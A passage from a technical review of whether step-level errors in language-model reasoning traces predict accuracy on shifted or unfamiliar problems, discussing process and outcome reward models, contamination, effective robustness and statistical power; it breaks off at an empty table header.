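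Wrong working could also lead to the right answer. Some models were trained only on a substitution followed by a move, then tested on a move followed by a substitution. They wrote the wrong intermediate string every time, a trace error rate of 100%, but their final-answer error rate was zero because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. Order does matter for a move and a reversal of the string, and when Zhao and colleagues used those operations, models trained on one order got no answers right on the other.

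Length caused similar failures. Models trained on four-letter strings got nothing fully right on strings of two, three, five or six letters.

The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and larger ones might generalise better. To check this, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two existing models on the same puzzles. The table shows the percentage of fully correct traces.

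| Test problems | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 100% | 100% |
| New pair of familiar operations | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| One operation instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations instead of two | 0% | 0.3% |
| Format noise at a level of 5% | 32.3% | 10.0% |

These results only partly answer the objection. Fine-tuning on problems with exactly two operations may teach even a capable model to write exactly two steps. A current reasoning model given an explanation of the operations could probably apply three in a row. The format test is also imperfect, because the noise inserts, deletes or replaces parts of the question. Deleting a letter from the string changes the problem itself, so some of that drop may not be due to format.

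### When the training data are secret

Zhao and colleagues also found that very little data can make a problem familiar. The models quickly learned a previously unseen pair of operations when about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data showed it. Developers of commercial models rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders can't rule out that a similarly small share of it resembled the test.

Test results sometimes hint at whether a model has seen the problems before. Huang and colleagues used problems from both the training and test parts of the MATH dataset. MetaMath-13B solved 32% of the original training problems and 5% of the original test problems. After simple edits to the problems, it solved 7% and 8%, so it had apparently memorised many of the training problems. o1-mini solved 94% and 95% of the originals, but this doesn't rule out memorisation, because a model that had seen both parts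 would also show no gap.

Even public training data may not show whether a model has seen a test set. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested OLMo2, whose training data is open, and could not establish whether their test sets were in it. Searching so much text was harder than they had expected, and most of their statistical checks were inconclusive.

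Writing new problems after a model's training ends rules out memorised answers, but the problems may still use familiar methods. If the training data are unknown, describing a shift from one named test set to another is safer than calling the second one out of distribution.

### Drops in accuracy

The simplest score is accuracy under shift, the share of the changed problems that a policy solves. If $A_{\text{ID}}$ is accuracy in distribution and $A_{\text{shift}}$ is accuracy under shift, then

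$$\text{absolute drop}=A_{\text{ID}}-A_{\text{shift}},\qquad \text{relative drop}=\frac{A_{\text{ID}}-A_{\text{shift}}}{A_{\text{ID}}}$$

Absolute and relative drops in accuracy can give very different impressions. On the hard edits, OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 87.8% to 72.4%, and MetaMath-13B fell from 21.2% to 5.7%. Both lost 15.4 percentage points, but o1-preview lost 18% of its original accuracy and MetaMath-13B lost 73%.

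Some researchers define robustness by a threshold. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) calls an image classifier robust if it is highly accurate and keeps at least 90% of its in-distribution accuracy under shift. None of the 18 mathematics models kept 90% of its original accuracy on the hard edits.

A drop can also mean that the new problems are harder. Huang and colleagues intended their hard edits to require deeper mathematics, so a model that understood the original problems perfectly could still do worse on the edited ones. Comparing many models on the same two test sets helps account for this, because the extra difficulty affects every model.

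### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues plotted accuracy under shift against accuracy in distribution for more than 3,000 image models. They first converted both accuracies with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, which turns a share between 0 and 1 into a position on the scale of the standard normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. On that scale the models often lay almost exactly on a straight line.

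The line explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and on a rebuilt version of it. For satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4% of the variation among 162 models. Training for longer, using more data of the same kind or changing the model's size moved a model along the line but rarely off it.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory for why this happens. Suppose a linear classifier has to separate two clouds of points. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and the spread within each cloud by $\gamma$, and it also moves the clouds in a random direction. If the data have many dimensions, then

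$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{shift}})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ID}})$$

With a ratio of 0.7, a classifier with 90% accuracy in distribution would score about 82% under shift, and one with 98% would score about 92%. The theory assumes that the direction of the shift does not depend on the classifier. If someone chooses the shift to exploit the weaknesses of particular models, the line can disappear. McCoy and colleagues took a similar approach, building their test from sentences on which a known shortcut fails.

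The line also fails in some ordinary cases. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images of breast tissue from a hospital absent from training. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 images lowered the share of variation that the line explained to 44%, but the share was 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can even make the correlation negative. A step measure could be most useful in cases like these, because in-distribution accuracy is a poor guide.

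The hard edits of MATH problems are not one of these cases. A line fitted on the probit scale to the published results for all 18 models explains about 96% of the variation in their accuracy on the hard edits. That leaves only about 4% for a step measure to explain, and some of that must be sampling error, since each accuracy comes from only 279 problems.

Effective robustness is the accuracy under shift beyond what the line predicts:

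$$\text{effective robustness}=A_{\text{shift}}-\beta(A_{\text{ID}})$$

Here $\beta(A_{\text{ID}})$ is the prediction from the fitted line, converted back to a percentage. The table gives this prediction for six of the 18 models.

| Model | Original problems | Hard edits | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 78.5% | 15.8 | 17% | −2 |
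| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2% | 67.0% | 21.1 | 24% | −1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 72.4% | 15.4 | 18% | +5 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 39.4% | 27.6 | 41% | −1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.8% | 27.2% | 31.5 | 54% | −6 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 5.7% | 15.4 | 73% | −2 |

GPT-4o's drop is much larger than o1-mini's, but both did about as well on the hard edits as their accuracy on the original problems predicts. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o1-preview were almost equal on the original problems but five points apart on the hard edits. A good measure of step-level errors would have to predict such differences, though the margin of error on each hard-edit accuracy is also about five points.

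Effective robustness can mislead when models have different training data. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that some image models looked unusually robust when in-distribution accuracy came from a single test set. The advantage shrank once they controlled for accuracy on several test sets that covered what each model had trained on. A policy could likewise score above the line on shifted word problems because its training data was closer to them.

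A policy can also gain effective robustness by getting worse at familiar problems, because that lowers the accuracy the line predicts for it under shift. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore also reports relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift that a training method causes. It found that gains in effective robustness do not always come with gains in relative robustness.

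### A test of the step error rate

To find out whether step errors add anything to this baseline, a researcher could train many policies separately on the same data, with different sizes and training methods. The researcher would measure each policy's step error rate and accuracy in distribution, and its accuracy under shift. People or a program would need to check steps only on familiar problems, so there would be no need for a judge that also works on the new ones. The last step is to fit an equation such as

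$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{shift}})=b_0+b_1\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ID}})+b_2\log(\text{size})+b_3\log(\text{length})+b_4E$$

where size is the number of parameters, length is the average number of steps per trace, and $E$ is the step error rate. If policies with fewer wrong steps do better under shift than their accuracy, size and trace length predict, $b_4$ is negative. The researcher should choose one definition of $E$ beforehand, because trying several and reporting the best invites a chance result. A further check is whether including $E$ improves predictions for policies that were not used to fit the equation.

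Controlling for other variables can greatly change a measured correlation. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models and tested whether geometric measures of a model's internals predict its loss (how badly it predicts text) on unfamiliar data. One measure, roughly the number of independent directions that the final internal states use, had a rank correlation of 0.83 with that loss. After a linear adjustment for model size and amount of training data, the correlation fell to 0.002.

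A different adjustment for the same two factors, based on a standard formula for how loss falls with scale, gave a correlation of 0.80. With all the training settings controlled, the correlation was 0.12, and the measure did not improve predictions for models left out of the fit. A correlation that depends so much on the method of adjustment is weak evidence, so a study of step errors should report results from more than one method.

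Whether to control for trace length is debatable. Longer traces give a policy more chances to make mistakes, which is a reason to adjust for length. But if a training method makes policies check their work, and checking makes them more robust and their traces longer, the adjustment could remove part of a real effect. It makes sense to report the result with and without the adjustment.

A test of step error rates should also compare them with predictors that are easier to measure. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to predict accuracy under shift from how often different models give the same answer, which requires no answer key for the new problems. If an answer key exists, testing the policy on a few hundred shifted problems is more direct than any prediction.

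A researcher comparing two predictors on the same policies should estimate the difference between their correlations directly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that checking whether the correlations' confidence intervals overlap doesn't test this difference, because both correlations come from the same models and outcomes.

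### Policies, checkpoints and problems

The test above compares policies, which suits someone choosing between finished models. A developer deciding when to stop training needs to know whether a fall in one policy's step error rate means that its accuracy under shift is rising. The developer can test this by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved at different points in training. Almost everything changes during training, so two quantities can be correlated across checkpoints without being otherwise related. Neighbouring checkpoints are also nearly the same model, so 50 of them provide much less evidence than 50 separate policies.

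Boglioni and colleagues dealt with the first of these problems. They fine-tuned models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested each checkpoint on one familiar dataset and seven unfamiliar ones. They predicted each checkpoint's accuracy on each unfamiliar dataset from its accuracy on the familiar one, then calculated the residual, the amount by which the checkpoint did better or worse than predicted. Finally, they measured how the residuals correlated between datasets. For some pairs of datasets, the correlation was positive in one model and negative in another.

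The results do not show that checkpoints beating their predicted performance on one unfamiliar dataset tend to do so on others, as we would expect if robustness were a single trait. A step measure that predicts success under one shift may therefore fail under another, so a convincing test needs several shifts.

A third comparison uses a single policy and tests whether a flawed trace on a problem predicts failure on a changed version of that problem. This is close to the original worry about the face-mask trace, and the paired problems in *MATH-Perturb* suit it well. A researcher would take the original problems that the policy solved, separate those with flawed traces from those with sound ones, and compare the policy's success on the matching hard edits. Difficult problems tend to produce both flawed traces and later failures, so the researcher would also have to control for difficulty,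 for example with the success rate of other policies on the same problem.

Suppose a policy solves 220 of the 279 originals, 33 of them with a flawed trace, and solves about 70% of the hard edits. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the flawed-trace group and the rest, their solve rates on the hard edits would have to differ by about 24 percentage points. A positive result would support the idea that wrong steps are a sign of a fragile method on that problem, but it would not show that policies with fewer wrong steps are more robust overall.

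### How many policies the test needs

A test's power is the chance that it detects a real effect of a given size. For a true correlation $r$, the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of policies required is approximately

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(r)}\right)^2+3$$

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. This gives about 29 policies for a correlation of 0.5 and 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Each control adds about one more, so with accuracy, size and trace length controlled, the numbers are 32 and 88. With only ten policies, as many as Uesato and colleagues had raters judge, the correlation would have to be about 0.79 without controls and 0.89 with all three.

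The formula assumes that the policies are independent. Ten versions of one base model that differ only in the random seed are closer to one policy than to ten.

Noise makes the task harder. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between policies. If the step error rate has a reliability of 0.5 and accuracy under shift has a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as

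$$0.6\times\sqrt{0.5\times0.8}=0.38$$

The number of policies required rises from about 19 to about 52.

A reliability of 0.5 is realistic for the step error rate. If raters check 200 right-answer traces per policy and the true trace error rate is around 3.5%, sampling error has a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If the true rates also differ by about that much between policies, half the measured variance is noise. With 800 traces per policy, the reliability would rise to 0.8 and the observed correlation to 0.48. The number of policies required would then fall to about 32.

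Noise can also create a correlation where there should be none. Suppose a policy's general ability determines its performance under shift, and the step error rate is only another sign of that ability. In-distribution accuracy is an imperfect measure of ability, so controlling for it doesn't fully control for ability. If ability correlates at 0.9 with both in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under shift, and at −0.7 with the step error rate, then the step error rate and accuracy under shift still correlate at −0.26 after controlling for in-distribution accuracy. Adding more policies makes this false result more convincing. The remedy is to measure in-distribution accuracy on many more problems, or to use a statistical model that accounts for its measurement error.

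### Floors and narrow ranges

A shift can be too severe for the test to work. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, many scores under shift were zero or close to it. If 50 policies all score between 0% and 1%, there is almost no variation to predict, even if some came much closer to the right answer than others. This is called a floor effect. The same problem occurs when every policy solves nearly everything, which is called a ceiling effect. Shifted problems that the policies solve roughly 20% to 80% of the time are more informative.

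Step error rates have a floor as well. A policy with a true trace error rate of 0.5% has a 37% chance of showing no flawed traces in a sample of 200, which would make it look the same as a policy that never makes such errors.

Comparing models that are too similar in ability causes a related problem, because noise and other differences between the models can easily hide small differences in ability. On the probit scale, the correlation between accuracy on the original problems and accuracy on the hard edits is 0.98 across all 18 models in *MATH-Perturb*, but 0.52 among the seven that solved between 26% and 44% of the originals.

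The correlation between step error rates and accuracy under shift also depends on how much the sampled models vary. Suppose the true correlation is 0.6 across a wide range of models. In a sample whose step error rates vary only half as much, it falls to about 0.35. Testing only the best current models could therefore miss a real relationship. Including very weak models makes a strong correlation easier to find, but that correlation may only reflect that weak models do badly at everything.

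## Mathematics models trained on steps compared with models trained on answers

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues published the first comprehensive comparison of step feedback and answer feedback on a language task. They also tried some of their policies on unfamiliar problems, which was a small version of the test described in the previous section. The policies are weak by current standards, and even the best got 12.7% of grade-school problems wrong.

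### One base model, several kinds of feedback

Every policy started from the same language model, which had 70 billion parameters. The researchers used 7,118 GSM8K problems for training and 1,319 for testing. They compared two main policies:

- The supervised policy learned to imitate the worked solutions that come with the dataset, so its feedback covered every step.
- The answer-trained policy started from a prompt with five worked examples and then went through expert iteration, training on those of its own solutions that had the right answer. The researchers ran five rounds of this and kept the round with the lowest error on the test problems, which slightly flatters the policy.

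Other policies received both kinds of training or were trained on solutions that a reward model had selected. At test time, each policy generated 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote or a reward model selected one. In the table, "answers" means training on solutions that passed the answer check.

| Training | Selection at test time | Trace error rate | Final-answer error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
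| Answers | Majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Worked solutions, then answers | Majority vote | 12.1% | 20.2% |
| Answers | Outcome reward model | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Worked solutions | Process reward model | 3.5% | 14.1% |
| Worked solutions, then answers | Outcome reward model | 3.7% | 14.2% |
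| Outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| Worked solutions, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Worked solutions, then process reward model | Process reward model | 3.8% | 12.9% |

With majority voting, the supervised and answer-trained policies got about the same share of answers wrong (22.3% and 23.5%). But 11.4% of the supervised policy's right answers came with a wrong step, compared with 19.8% for the answer-trained policy.

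The raters often disagreed about these traces, so the size of that gap is uncertain. The supervised policy has the lower rate whether we count only the traces that both raters flagged (4.8% versus 7.9%) or all those that either rater flagged (18.0% versus 31.7%). With 200 traces per policy, though, the smaller gap could be due to chance.

The two policies nearly tied on answers only when the answers were chosen by vote. When each policy wrote a single solution, always taking the most probable next token, the supervised policy got 41.1% of the answers wrong and the answer-trained policy got 36.4% wrong.

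The supervised policy learned from solutions written by people, while the answer-trained policy learned from its own, so part of the gap in trace errors may come from the quality of the examples. Further training on answers barely changed the supervised policy's trace error rate (11.4% before, 12.1% after), so answer feedback doesn't seem to make a policy's steps worse once it has learned good ones.

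### Low trace error without step labels

The supervised policy's trace error rate fell from 11.4% to 4.4% when an outcome reward model chose the solution, and to 3.5% when a process reward model did. The answer-trained policy's rate fell proportionally less, from 19.8% to 12.4%. When the researchers replaced the answer check in its training with an outcome reward model, the rate dropped to 5.5%, although they had labelled no steps for that policy or its reward model.

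Uesato and colleagues attribute this to what the outcome reward model learned. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched its own training labels only 77% of the time. The two sets of labels differ when, for example, a solution first goes wrong at step 4. The first three steps have the training label "incorrect" because the final answer is wrong, but human annotators label them "correct". The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer itself. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics.

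The finding may not carry over to harder problems. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that earlier outcome-trained reward models are weak at locating wrong steps on ProcessBench. In the paper's own method, TIPS, the reward model writes out its reasoning before judging a step. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way, with feedback only on outcomes, reached an average F1 of 85.2, so answer labels can still produce a good step checker.

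A low trace error rate had a practical benefit on familiar problems. When Uesato and colleagues let their systems skip the 30% of problems on which the reward model was least confident, the supervised policy's answer error fell about fivefold, to 2.7% with the process reward model, but the answer-trained policy's fell only threefold. They suggest that a reward model's confidence is more reliable when flawed steps rarely accompany right answers, but say the effect needs more study.

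Newer models still reach right answers by bad reasoning, but how often depends heavily on the problems. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human checkers found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of 117 right answers to olympiad-type problems. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and found that the answer and the reasoning were almost always both right or both wrong. Easier problems or a more lenient judge could explain the difference.

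### The pre-algebra test

Uesato and colleagues tested their policies on unfamiliar problems using 633 pre-algebra problems from the MATH dataset. They left out problems with diagrams and converted the mathematical notation to plain text, to change the problems but not the format. The policies got no examples or extra training.

For five of the systems, the researchers measured the trace error rate on GSM8K and the answer error on pre-algebra with the same selection rule:

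| Training | Selection | Trace error rate, GSM8K | Final-answer error rate, pre-algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Majority vote | 19.8% | 65.7% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% | 67.6% |
| Worked solutions, then answers | Majority vote | 12.1% | 63.3% |
| Worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 4.4% | 65.4% |
| Worked solutions | Process reward model | 3.5% | 67.7% |

The systems' trace error rates and their error rates on the transfer problems have a correlation of about −0.29. The correlation would be positive if fewer trace errors went with better transfer. The system with the most trace errors did slightly better on pre-algebra than the one with the fewest. Uesato and colleagues likewise saw no noticeable trend by type of supervision.

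But this is weak evidence against a link. With 633 problems, each pre-algebra figure has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, and the standard deviation of the five figures is 1.8. Chance alone could produce differences of that size if all five systems had the same true error rate. (The systems answered the same problems, which makes comparisons between them somewhat more precise than this suggests.)

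Three of the five rows also use the same supervised policy with different selection rules, so the table compares only three policies. Even with five independent policies, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.93 to 0.80.

Final-answer accuracy is usually a strong predictor of accuracy under distribution shift, but it does no better here. Across the same five rows, answer error on GSM8K has a correlation of −0.16 with answer error on pre-algebra. Since this comparison doesn't detect the usual relationship between familiar and unfamiliar accuracy, it is unlikely to detect a weaker one involving steps.

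The researchers also tested a sixth system, their best on GSM8K, which they trained on worked solutions and then with an outcome reward model. They used a reward model to select the traces for its trace error rate (3.4%) but a majority vote to select its pre-algebra answers, so its two figures come from different selection methods, unlike those of the other systems. The paper gives two values for its pre-algebra error, 64.6% in the main text and 63.2% in an appendix. Adding this system moves the correlation to −0.11 with the first value and 0.03 with the second.

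All the systems failed on roughly two thirds of the problems. By contrast, the paper cites an error rate of 29% on pre-algebra for Minerva, a much larger model with more mathematics in its training data. The policies probably failed mainly because they had never learned the mathematics, and they could not have learned it from either kind of feedback on grade-school problems.

The process reward model's benefit also disappeared on pre-algebra, where the supervised policy's answer error was 67.6% without it and 67.7% with it. On GSM8K, the model had cut that error from 22.3% to 14.1%. The small set of human labels used to train it covered only grade-school problems.

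### Checking steps on unseen exams

A process reward model trained on much more human feedback did generalise to new problems. Lightman and colleagues tested it on questions from recent American exams: the AP tests in calculus, chemistry and physics, and the AMC mathematics competitions. The exams appeared after the researchers had compiled the model's pre-training data, so the model can't have memorised them. Chemistry and physics were also new subjects for the process reward model, which had learned to judge steps on MATH problems.

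One policy, based on GPT-4, wrote 100 solutions to each question. The researchers compared three ways of choosing among them. The table gives the share of questions on which each method chose the right answer.

| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
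| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

(The text of the paper gives the total as 224 questions, but the rows add up to 234.)

The process reward model did best on every exam. The outcome reward model did worse than a simple vote on all three AP exams, and its small overall advantage over voting comes entirely from the AMC questions. Some of these gaps are only two or three questions, so only the overall pattern deserves much weight.

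Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the two reward models' training sets were not directly comparable. The outcome reward model trained on about ten times as much data, drawn at random, while the process reward model trained mostly on wrong solutions that the researchers had picked because they looked convincing. In a smaller experiment, they trained reward models on identical solutions and changed only the labels, which came from the large process reward model or from checking the final answer. The models trained on step labels still performed clearly better, but the researchers tested all of these models only on MATH.

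The same policy wrote all the solutions, so its step error rate was the same in every column. The exam results therefore show that checking steps is a good way to choose among solutions in a new subject, but not whether a policy that makes fewer wrong steps would do better there.

These results support one part of the hypothesis. The process reward model could help only if, among solutions to the same exam question, those with steps it rated higher were more often correct. But we would expect this pattern wherever a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, and it doesn't mean that a policy's step errors on familiar problems predict its success on unfamiliar ones.

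On familiar problems, Lightman and colleagues' process reward model outperformed a model trained on answer feedback, while the DeepMind study's process reward model had shown little advantage. Lightman and colleagues think the amount of feedback explains the difference, as their labels covered nearly 50 times as many solutions. The same explanation may apply to the results on unfamiliar problems, although the two studies also used different base models and distribution shifts.

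### Wrong steps in the training solutions

Studies of the solutions that models learn from also provide evidence that step errors affect success on hard problems. In *Guiding Through Complexity*, He, Yin and Peng (2024) studied teacher models that get most of their answers wrong. They trained Llama-3-8B on easier mathematics, then trained copies of it on different teachers' solutions to hard problems. They tested these students on five sets of problems from competitions and entrance exams.

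The share of training solutions with a wrong final answer had little effect on the student model's accuracy on MATH, which varied by only 4.6 points as that share rose from 0% to 100%. The choice of teacher model mattered much more. A student trained on GPT-4o-mini's solutions, 90% of which had wrong answers, scored 44.8% on MATH. A student trained on solutions from Command-R-2024-08, 87.7% of which had wrong answers, scored only 32.8%.

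To find out why, the researchers read 60 solutions with wrong answers from each of five teacher models and counted the wrong steps. A step was wrong if it was illogical or irrelevant, but not if it only carried forward an earlier error. The average share of wrong steps per solution was 11.7% for GPT-4o-mini, 30.2% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, 34.7% for GPT-3.5-turbo, 40.0% for Command-R-2024-08 and 62.6% for Command-R-2024-03.

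In a further experiment with three of these teachers, the students also trained on a shared set of easier subproblems, 10% of which had wrong answers.

| Teacher (share of wrong steps) | MATH | SAT-Math | Gaokao-Mathcloze | Olympic-Arena | JEE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (11.7%) | 46.8% | 61.0% | 37.3% | 19.2% | 8.7% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct (30.2%) | 31.2% | 54.5% | 23.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
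| Command-R-2024-03 (62.6%) | 24.6% | 47.7% | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.5% |

Student models whose teachers made fewer wrong steps did better on four of the five tests, often by a wide margin. The exception is JEE-Bench, a set of 163 problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, where all three students did badly.

These results fit the idea that a student model learns more from a solution's steps than from its final answer. GPT-4o-mini's wrong solutions contained an average of only 1.36 wrong steps out of about 13, so the student still had mostly correct reasoning to learn from. He and colleagues suggest that this is why replacing correct solutions with wrong ones did so little harm.

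But the teachers differ in more than their error rates. A better model may choose better methods, explain them more fully or write in a style that is easier to imitate. He and colleagues propose a cleaner experiment, in which a researcher takes one teacher's solutions and inserts additional wrong steps. (They are also inconsistent about whether GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini wrote the first set of wrong solutions.)

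These results also don't test the hypothesis directly, because the error rates describe the training data and the researchers didn't measure how many wrong steps the students wrote. The tests weren't entirely unfamiliar either, since all the students had trained on hard competition and exam problems. A teacher's step error rate may well predict how much a student learns even if the student's own rate doesn't predict how well it handles unfamiliar problems.

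In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write solutions to mathematics problems. They then trained two versions of each of five student models, one only on solutions with right answers and the other only on solutions with wrong answers. Both versions of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.5% accuracy on mathematics tests. On tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the version trained on wrong answers scored 66.2% and the other scored 51.4%. In all five models, the version trained on wrong answers scored roughly 10 to 15 points higher on these general tests.

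Tian and colleagues credit the variety of the wrong solutions, which they think keeps a student model from overfitting to a few standard patterns. The advantage was less consistent in the other direction. When the training questions covered general knowledge, training on wrong answers led to better mathematics results in three of the five models and slightly worse results in the other two.

This is evidence against the common practice of discarding solutions with wrong answers, but it is weaker evidence about wrong steps. The researchers sorted solutions by their final answers, and a solution with a wrong answer can consist mostly of good steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro put 2,599 of the 3,660 wrong mathematics solutions in a category called "Evaluation System" and only 222 under logical or calculation errors. The category's name suggests a problem with the grading, so many of the solutions may have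 contained little bad reasoning.

*Stepwise-Querying* (2026) summarises research from 2025 that supports the same conclusion. Solutions with wrong answers were still useful for teaching a model to write long traces, while shuffling or deleting steps did more harm.

### Newer policies

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, repeated the comparison on GSM8K with a current training method and a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They rewarded one policy for right answers and another for its steps. The step reward was the share of the policy's steps whose results matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for traces that were much too long.

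The step-trained policy solved 63.7% of the test problems and the answer-trained policy solved 53.8%. But when the researchers examined the reasoning on 45 problems, only 22% of the step-trained policy's traces were valid, compared with 40% of the answer-trained policy's. This reverses the pattern in the DeepMind study, where accuracy was similar and the supervised policy had sounder steps. It also contradicts the paper's abstract, according to which step rewards increase step validity.

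The step-trained policy wrote longer traces, and even the share of its steps that matched the reference was lower (64% against 77%). Palandye and colleagues found that it often repeated steps or contradicted itself. A policy trained on a mixture of 90% step reward and 10% answer reward did much better: its accuracy was 61.1%, and 60% of its traces were valid.

With 45 problems and one training run per policy, the difference between 22% and 40% could be chance. The experiment still gives some reason not to assume that a model trained on steps makes fewer wrong steps. However, a reward for matching reference calculations is a crude substitute for a human judgment of each step. Palandye and colleagues tested only on GSM8K, so they have no results on transfer.

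A study outside mathematics does report such results. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to imitate a stronger model's traces on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from American medical licensing exams. They compared the model before and after training, using another language model, Kimi-K2.6, to check each step for factual errors.

| Test questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Step error fraction before | Step error fraction after |
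|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 72.9% | 76.3% | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| MedMCQA | 59.6% | 59.4% | 32.2% | 49.5% |
| MedBullets5 | 53.4% | 57.4% | 65.5% | 78.4% |

With a majority vote over 64 samples, the gain on MedQA was larger, from 74.7% to 84.4%.

The rise in step errors doesn't seem to be an artefact of the judge. It persisted with other judges, and when Kimi-K2.6 was not given the right answer. A clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing which model had written them also found a higher error rate after training (40.7%, against 27.4% before). Even on the 784 MedQA questions that the model's checked traces answered correctly both before and after training, the share of wrong steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

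In the DeepMind study, the supervised policy produced fewer flawed traces when it imitated worked solutions than when it was trained on answers, but in the study by Jiang and colleagues, imitation made the steps worse. Jiang and colleagues argue that a capable student model can copy the form of an expert explanation without the knowledge behind it, and that a multiple-choice answer does little to constrain the explanation. They don't extend this claim to mathematics, and they treat their checks on GSM8K and MATH as showing the limits of the effect.

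The trained model did about equally well on MedMCQA and four points better on MedBullets5, although that gain could be chance because MedBullets5 has only 298 questions. Predictions based on its step errors on MedQA would have been for worse results on both. However, none of the improvement on MedQA carried over to MedMCQA, as would be expected if the model had learned to pick right answers for bad reasons. The training may also have taught the model medical facts that raised its accuracy while its explanations got worse, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the wrong steps.

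## Small models on tasks where a program checks every step

In most of the comparisons so far, people or language models decided which steps were wrong, and their mistakes could be as large as the differences between policies. Artificial problems avoid this source of error. When a program generates a problem from fixed rules, those rules determine every quantity and how each one follows from the others, so the program can check a trace without any judgement. Checking takes so little effort that researchers can examine thousands of traces instead of 200.

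The tasks are narrow, and the models are usually small and trained on little else. The program applies its definition of an error consistently, but a person chose that definition, and it can be too strict or too lax.

### Word problems built from a graph

iGSM is a generator of artificial grade-school word problems, which Ye, Xu and colleagues created to study how language models learn to reason. Each problem lists facts in random order and asks for one quantity. Puduppully and colleagues give an example, which in plainer English contains four facts:

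- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

The question is how many organs each salt marsh has. The generator stores the problem as a dependency graph, in which arrows run to each quantity from the ones needed to compute it. All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after division by 23 counts, so 21 + 18 is 16. The correct trace defines one quantity per step and gives it a letter:

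1. Ilea per manatee: w = 18
2. Manatees per marsh: A = 3 + w = 21
3. Salivary glands per manatee: Q = A = 21
4. Organs per manatee: m = Q + w = 21 + 18 = 16
5. Organs per marsh: z = A × m = 21 × 16 = 14

This problem takes five operations. The walruses are irrelevant, and the solver has to work out that it needs the number of organs per manatee, which does not appear in any of the facts.

A trace is valid if it passes four checks:

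- It defines every letter before using it.
- Each step uses exactly the inputs that the graph prescribes.
- The arithmetic is right modulo 23.
- The last step defines the quantity that the question asks for.

If step 4 used A + w instead of Q + w, it would fail the second check, even though A and Q are both 21. But the program doesn't check how a step combines its inputs, so a step that multiplies the right numbers in the wrong pairs can pass and produce a wrong answer. This happened in 20 of 4,096 traces for 15-operation problems.

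### From 15 operations to 23

Puduppully and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, using only correct traces with no unnecessary steps. They then tested it on 4,096 new problems at each of several lengths.

It solved 98.8% of the 15-operation problems. If errors are independent and equally likely at every operation, this implies an error rate of about 0.08% per operation, and the forecast for 23 operations is

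$$0.988^{23/15}\approx 98.2\%$$

The model actually solved 58.0%. The table shows the forecast and the results at four lengths.

| Operations | Forecast accuracy | Actual accuracy | Valid traces | Trace error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
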